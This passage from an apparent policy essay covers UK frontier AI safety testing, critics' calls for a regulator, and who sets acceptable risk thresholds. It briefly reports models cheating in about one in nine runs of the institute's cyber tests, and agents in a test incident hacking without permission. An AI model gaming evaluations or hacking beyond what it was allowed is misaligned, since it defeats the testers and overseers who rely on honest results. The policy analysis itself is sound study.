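The Ada Lovelace Institute expected such a system to cost more than £100 million a year, possibly funded by industry fees. Andrew Strait, an associate director there, said that current methods for testing models could provide useful insights but lacked robust standards, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

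The warning about access was right, though not for the reason it gave. As of May 2024, three of the four main developers had not given the UK institute the early access it had asked for. Developers later commonly shared models before release, and the interruption of autumn 2026 came from the White House, which a British statute could not have overruled.

The fear of gaming also came partly true when the institute later caught models cheating in about one in nine runs of its cyber tests, with no sign that their developers had told them to.

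Later events have weakened the claim that testing is "meaningless" without a power to block releases. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model. The model may have other flaws, but the institute got these fixed without any legal power. *Mission critical* had also left open whether the excitement about AI was the peak of a hype cycle, and the models of 2026 have settled that question.

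The argument about context matters most, but it is much stronger for some risks than for others. Nobody can tell whether an AI system will treat benefit claimants fairly without looking at the claimants, the officials and the rules. A terrorist chooses his own setting and will remove the safeguards if he can. If he downloads an open-weight model, there may be no finished product for a regulator to inspect, and testing the model by itself is then fairly close to testing it in real use.

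eWeek noted that in the tests behind the July 2026 incident, the institute had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, which limits what the results say about ordinary customers. That was a sensible way to measure the most an attacker could get out of the models. It would be a poor way to find out what a customer will experience.

The incident supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view, even for extreme risks, because the agents' behaviour depended on the test setup as well as on the models. An institute can measure how well a model can hack on an isolated network, but to learn when the model will hack without permission, it has to study the conditions in which people will run the model.

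### What the critics want now

The Ada Lovelace Institute has become more positive about the UK institute's model testing and more worried about enforcement. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for a future AI law, including one on who decides what "safe AI" means (MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025)). By July 2026 it credited the UK institute with world-class technical capacity but called it disconnected from regulatory action (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). It now wants a dedicated regulator that can demand access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they cause harm.

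This is a better argument than the one from 2024. It starts from the premise that the specialists can find problems, and is about who has to act on them.

Ministers have resisted a general law. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese reports that a lawyer called this an overstatement, because copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without a licence, but training a model isn't itself forbidden. Even if Narayan were right, a rule about training in Britain would not affect models that American companies build and British people use.

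On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, saying that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). But in October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) had reported that ministers wanted broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, through a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The two positions are compatible if ministers want the option of testing a model without a duty to test every one.

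### How much danger is too much?

Even a perfect estimate of how much a model helps an attacker would not settle how much help the public should tolerate. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and the first was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), argued that the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision.

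At present other people make most of these decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which test results would make a model too dangerous to release | The developer, under its own policy or the EU's code of practice |
| Whether to release a model in Britain despite known weaknesses | The developer |
| Whether to restrict or recall a model in the EU | The developer first, then the European Commission if it uses its powers |
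| Whether foreigners may use an American model | The developer, unless the US government intervenes, as it did in June 2026 |

A perfectly honest company would still tend to accept more risk than the public should. Suppose there is a probability P that a new model would lead to a disaster costing L, and that a short delay to improve its safeguards would prevent it. The delay costs D whether or not the model is dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile if

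P × L > D, or P > D/L

If the delay costs £50 million and the disaster would cost £50 billion, society should wait whenever P is above 0.1%. But the company would pay for only part of the disaster, through lawsuits and lost business. If its share is s, it gains from waiting only if

P > D/(sL)

If the company's share s is 1%, its threshold is 10%. If the best estimate of P is 2%, the company does better by launching the model, but society would do better to wait. The House of Commons committee also listed weak liability rules among its ten gaps. Stronger rules would raise s and bring the two thresholds closer, but they could not make them equal for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage.

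Suppose the government did set a limit, and said that a model may cause at most T extra expected deaths a year. The testers would then have to turn this into something they can measure. If the number of attempted attacks each year, N, is the same with or without the model, and each success kills H people on average, the model may raise an attacker's chance of success by no more than

T/(N × H)

If there are 100 attempts a year and each success kills 10,000 people, a limit of one expected death a year allows a model to raise an attempt's chance of success by one in a million. A limit of 100 expected deaths allows a rise of one in 10,000. If nobody would succeed without the model, confirming even the looser limit would require about 30,000 novices to try with the model's help and all fail, whereas Hong's laboratory trial had 153 people.

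In practice testers have to use a substitute measure, such as a score on questions about laboratory work, and someone has to decide which score corresponds to a risk of one in 10,000. That choice will largely determine how much danger the public lives with, so it would be good to involve an ethicist, or at least someone who has to explain the choice to Parliament.

### Asking the public

Campaigners for regulation often cite opinion research. In a House of Commons debate in December 2025, the MP Anneliese Dodds cited research in which 72% of people said proper regulation would make them more comfortable with AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, cites 89% support for an independent regulator in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026). Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, also finds that people favour stricter, binding controls, and argues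 that AI should be "safe before sale".

These figures are good evidence that people want someone in charge, but they are very little help in deciding where to set a threshold. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should be safe hasn't said how long she would wait for a new medical tool if the delay made a terrorist attack slightly less likely. To answer that, she would need evidence, time and a chance to argue with people who disagree.

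The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation knew how to consult the public. In the research behind its transparency standard, people's views informed a decision about AI, though that decision was about disclosure and not about how much danger to accept. The best British model for consulting people on acceptable danger is still the fertility authority's consultation on mitochondrial disease, held before Parliament voted.

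Frontier AI would be harder for a citizens' panel to assess. The institute keeps the details of its riskiest tests secret, so the panel would have to work from summaries or get security clearance. The panel's conclusions might also be out of date within months if they referred to particular models. It could more usefully consider trade-offs, such as how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, and leave specialists to apply the answer to each new model.

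### The case for a narrow remit

The best reason for leaving ordinary harms out of the institute's remit is that it has so few people. After 11 weeks Hogarth had recruited ten researchers with experience of frontier AI, and he said that companies were offering such people ten times the pay. Using them to check recruitment software for bias would also waste much of what they know, because that job needs statisticians, employment lawyers and access to an employer's records more than skill at jailbreaking models.

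Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, made a similar distinction at the Lords hearing. A chatbot giving bad financial advice is a product safety problem, and the financial regulator can set standards for it. But if a large model may be able to design a dangerous molecule, someone has to test it thoroughly, perhaps before release.

Other bodies cover many ordinary harms, and some have powers the Centre never had. Narayan told Parliament's human rights committee that organisations using AI, including government departments, remain accountable for discriminatory results, and that the institute often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator (UK Parliament transcript). The government also plans a single independent regulator for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*).

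In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute found limited evidence that current AI assurance methods are effective, and warned that many rely on organisations assessing themselves and choosing what to disclose, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). Problems can also fall outside every regulator's remit. The Centre used to look for those gaps, and Holmes has proposed a statutory AI Authority that would resume this work, coordinate the regulators and monitor systemic risks.

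Another argument for separate bodies is that common problems tend to crowd out rare ones. Biased software produces complaints, court cases and newspaper stories every year, whereas an engineered epidemic produces none until it happens. The AI Barometer's scoring crowded out unlikely disasters in this way. The reverse can also happen. When ministers became alarmed about extreme risks in 2023, everyday harms lost their attention, and two years later the institute's remit no longer included bias. Having two bodies with separate budgets gives some protection against both problems.

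The conflict between addressing present harms and addressing future ones is also easy to exaggerate. Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, told TIME in 2023 that there are sometimes trade-offs between the two but also many common solutions. For instance, a legal right to inspect a model would help both a team testing it for racial bias and a team testing whether it gives help with weapons.

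### A wider role that stays technical

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to do more, partly because it can no longer count on seeing American models early. They propose that it help build Britain's AI assurance industry. The institute would define what a firm must be able to do to check AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that qualify. They also want the institute to lead research in underdeveloped areas, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace its actions.

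They admit that the first proposal would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. Doing less pre-release testing would free some of the staff's time. They think the institute should stay out of funding research and running AI projects in the public sector. The warning about funding research comes late, because the institute already funds outside teams through its Alignment Project. Giving out grants may take less of the engineers' time than running tests, but someone still has to judge the applications.

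This is closest to the Centre's 2021 plan for an assurance industry, except that the institute has people who know how to test the systems. It would not bring back the work on bias, but many of the firms the institute helped would check products for hospitals, banks and councils, so ordinary users might benefit indirectly. Writing the standards would take experienced testers, though, and they would have to come from the teams that test frontier models unless the extra £120 million promised in October pays for new ones.
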